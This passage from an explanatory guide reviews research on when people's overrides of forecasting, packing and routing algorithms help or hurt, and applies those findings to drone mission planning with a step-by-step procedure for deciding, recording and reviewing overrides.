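New parts have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, dealers buy its parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are selling. The buyers got this information by talking to the manufacturers. For older parts, the algorithm already had years of sales data, and the buyers apparently had little to add. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at another large retailer, where managers' overrides helped when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain,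 but could do harm when managers were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

The stores that ignored the overrides in the car-parts trial were chosen at random, so the trial measured the overrides' effect on profit. It did not test requiring buyers to give a reason for each override, which might have prevented many of the bad ones.

### Large changes, small changes and optimism

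Demand forecasts offer a much larger sample of human corrections. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 software-generated forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Staff had adjusted 75 percent of them.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that adjustments to forecasts reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points at the three companies that were not retailers. Large adjustments usually helped, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, more than a third of which went in the wrong direction. If the companies had made only the downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by over 20 points. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to a general bias toward optimism.

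Fildes and Goodwin argue that large adjustments do better because they take courage. A manager who makes a big change will have to answer for it if it goes wrong, so they are likely to have good information. Many small changes seemed to be made only to show that someone had looked at the forecast. If this explanation is right, the size of a change indicates good information but doesn't itself improve results, and telling people to make bigger changes would only make size a less reliable sign. Size is already a weaker sign in a drone mission, where a blunder can also cause a large drop in score.

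An operator who adds a task to a mission because a drone "should be able to fit it in" is making an optimistic upward adjustment. No study cited here tested whether such edits fail more often than cautious ones, but a team could check this in a log of overrides.

### Starting from the algorithm's answer

People also make poor use of good information. In the experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. This raised their prediction errors by 20 to 61 percent.

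For example, suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 loaves, and the manager's own guess for an ordinary day is 80. The manager also knows that a street festival will add 30 sales, which the algorithm's data doesn't include. On an ordinary day, averaging the two predictions gives 90, which lowers the algorithm's prediction even though the manager has no special information to justify the change. On the day of the festival, the manager's guess rises to 110 and the average to 105. That increase is too small, because the best estimate is the algorithm's 100 plus the extra 30, or 130.

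In one experiment, showing people which factors the algorithm used cut their errors by 25 percent. In another, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information cut errors by 34 percent. An operator can apply the same idea by starting from the planner's plan and changing only what the smoke affects, instead of drawing up a separate plan and looking for a compromise between the two.

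This is compatible with an older result that seems to contradict it. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) found that a combination of model and manager always beat either one alone in five business forecasting situations. Averaging can cancel out independent errors and still waste information that matters only on certain days. An operator could average two estimates of a flight time but not two assignments, because half of A can't go to task 3.

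The planner's past mistakes can also distort the operator's judgment of the current case. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to an AI forecasting system. People corrected a system's errors more strongly when it was labelled as AI, even if it performed the same as a conventional one. But they made smaller adjustments as the system improved. McKinley and colleagues advise people to step in only when they know of a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a strike at a supplier.

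### Changes that make the work easier

Some overrides don't rest on any belief about the plan's quality. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from the packing algorithm's instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. They distinguish *information deviations*, in which a worker knows a better solution, from *complexity deviations*, in which the worker can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly. For example, a worker may use a bigger box because fitting everything into a tight one can take longer.

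Sun and colleagues responded by changing the algorithm to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjust the instructions in advance. In a randomized trial, this cut the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5 to 23.8 percent for the targeted packages, and packing time fell by 4.5 percent on average. An operator who keeps simplifying a planner's routes may likewise find them too complicated to supervise, which would be a reason to change the planner rather than argue over each edit.

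A delivery courier's choice of route is closer to the choice of a drone's path. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) analyzed 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops, drawn from a dataset of about 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. At each stop, they calculated the fastest way to finish the route and compared it with where the courier went next.

Couriers chose the calculated next stop 47 percent of the time. With two packages left, they did so 65 percent of the time, but with 14 or more left, less than 30 percent. They preferred nearby stops, even when a longer trip now would have saved time later. The effect on predicted travel time was large:

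| Routes | Median extra time compared with the fastest route | Share of routes at least as fast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 6.2% |
| Experienced couriers | 54% | 6.2% |
| Inexperienced couriers | 55% | 6.5% |
| Short routes | 29% | 11.5% |
| Long routes | 80% | 0.2% |

Experience hardly changed the typical route, but it seems to have prevented some very bad ones. Experienced couriers' routes were on average 83 percent longer than the fastest, while inexperienced couriers' were 125 percent longer. Extreme routes affect these averages more than they affect the typical route.

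The couriers might have been avoiding traffic jams missing from the model. If so, the routes that looked slowest should have taken less time than predicted, but Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found no such correlation.

The comparison is still weaker evidence about overrides than it appears. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul calculated the fastest routes themselves and did not know which navigation tools the couriers had, so couriers may never have seen the routes they "rejected". The median route took 51 percent longer than the model predicted for it, which suggests that the model underestimated travel times in general. The data also lack information about customers, some of whom may have asked for delivery at a particular time. The safest conclusion is that people plan long sequences poorly by eye. An operator should therefore be more careful about reordering a drone's ten remaining stops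 than about removing one stop that it can't reach.

### When people pursue another goal

At the retailer Fildes and Goodwin studied, upward adjustments to sales forecasts raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent. But the staff often wanted a figure that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shelves wouldn't run empty, rather than a prediction of the most likely sales. By that standard, many of the adjustments may have been sensible, although the retailer had never worked out how much spare stock it wanted.

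In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) studied almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe. They found that the bakers overruled the system partly because of what they could see and sense on the spot, and partly for reasons of craft unrelated to economic efficiency.

The rule above applies when an override is based on a disputed fact. It doesn't apply when an operator keeps a robot in reserve, because the operator isn't claiming that smoke is present and there is no $p$ to estimate. Instead, the operator has to say how much the reserve is worth, and the override is worthwhile if that value is more than $C + D$. If the operator doesn't have the authority to set the value, someone else has to set it.

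### From shops to missions

The percentages from shops and warehouses don't apply to drone missions. A retailer makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and sees the sales figures afterwards, while an operator may face a particular problem once, with a minute to think. Moving one task can also move several more, whereas changing one sales forecast doesn't change the others. Overrides are therefore more disruptive in a mission and need stronger evidence.

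Missions favor the operator in another respect. A planner working in a town just after an earthquake has little history to learn from, like an algorithm that stocks brand-new car parts, and an operator with a live camera may have information the planner lacks. The OPS-USERS results fit this, since people helped most with searching, where the planner was shortsighted. It seems reasonable to expect overrides based on a specific outside fact to do better than those based on a general feeling, in missions as in shops, but nobody has measured how much better.

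The field studies also provide little evidence about overrides that people should have made but didn't. Liel and Zalmanson (2025) investigated this error in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, using four studies based on research into social conformity. They propose that people sometimes give up their own judgment because an algorithm has legitimacy in their workplace, much as people might go along with a group. A manager who treats every override as a failure would add to that pressure. The threshold for overrides should discourage weak ones without making operators afraid to report hazards such as smoke.

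### Where the rule does not apply

Legal duties come before any comparison of scores. A high score doesn't make a forbidden strike permissible, and being 95 percent sure of the target doesn't authorize an operator to release a weapon. A duty can also require an override that the rule would reject. If the operator has to stop a strike whenever civilians may be present, they must do so even if the probability is far below 2/3 and the plan then needs extensive repair. The software should remove forbidden plans before it compares the rest.

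Some losses have no agreed value. In the earthquake example, ground robot A bids 10 for the delivery and drone B bids 6, so sending B gives up 4 points. Suppose disruption adds 1 point and the building has a one in ten chance of collapsing under the robot. The override is worthwhile if a collapse is worse than losing 50 points, or five such deliveries. People may easily agree that it is, even if they could never agree on an exact value for a collapse.

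This doesn't work if both choices could lead to deaths, for instance because the drone would bring the medicine too late. An operator can also abuse it by imagining a disaster big enough to justify any override, however unlikely that disaster is. Someone with the proper authority needs to set a policy for such cases in advance.

The rule also compares only averages. If smoke is 50 percent likely, keeping the original four-task plan is worth 27 points on average and the best repair is worth 26, so the rule favors the original. But the original may be worth only 24 points, while the repair is worth 26 either way. If the mission fails below 25 points, the operator should choose the repair.

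Operators often have no time to do the calculation. For a common claim such as "B can't do task 3", the software has the values of $L$ and $C$, so it can show the threshold in a message such as "worth changing if you are more than 67 percent sure". The operator then only has to judge how likely the claim is to be true.

The operator can sometimes delay the decision without lowering the score. In the four-task case, only the assignment of tasks 1 and 3 depends on the smoke. A does task 2 and B does task 4 in both the original plan and the best repair, so if the order of tasks doesn't affect the score, the vehicles can do those two first while the operator finds out about the smoke.

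### Deciding, recording and reviewing

A record is useful only if it includes the reason for each override. Fildes and Goodwin cite a survey in which 69 percent of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but they found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. They also recommend examining large errors to improve the forecasts, without assigning blame.

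According to IESE Business School, managers at the fashion retailer Zara who had most often overridden a decision tool followed it more closely after they received clear feedback on the revenue they had achieved. That is an improvement only if their earlier overrides were bad, so a review should measure results, not just how closely people follow the tool.

One bad outcome doesn't show that an override was wrong. If an operator makes 100 overrides with a $p$ of 0.79 and the best repair, about 79 gain 2 points each and 21 lose 4 points each. The net gain is about 74 points, even though about one override in five looks like a mistake afterwards.

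A workable procedure would be:

1. Rule out anything that the law or the operator's authority forbids, and carry out any change that a duty requires.
2. Name the fact that the planner lacks. If there isn't one, name the goal that the score leaves out. If there is neither, keep the plan.
3. Enter the fact if the planner can use it. Otherwise, preview the order with the best available repair, and look at the cost and at the tasks that would move.
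4. Compare the probability with the threshold. If they are close, check the fact or start with tasks that are the same in both plans.
5. Give the order a condition that ends it.
6. Record the reason, the estimated probability, the predicted cost and the plan that the order replaced. The software can fill in everything except the reason and the probability.
7. After the mission, find out whether the fact was true, and simulate both plans with what people know by then. Check some unchanged plans too, since missed problems otherwise never enter the record.
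8. Update the operator's hit and false-alarm rates. If the same reason keeps coming up, add it to the planner's data or score function.
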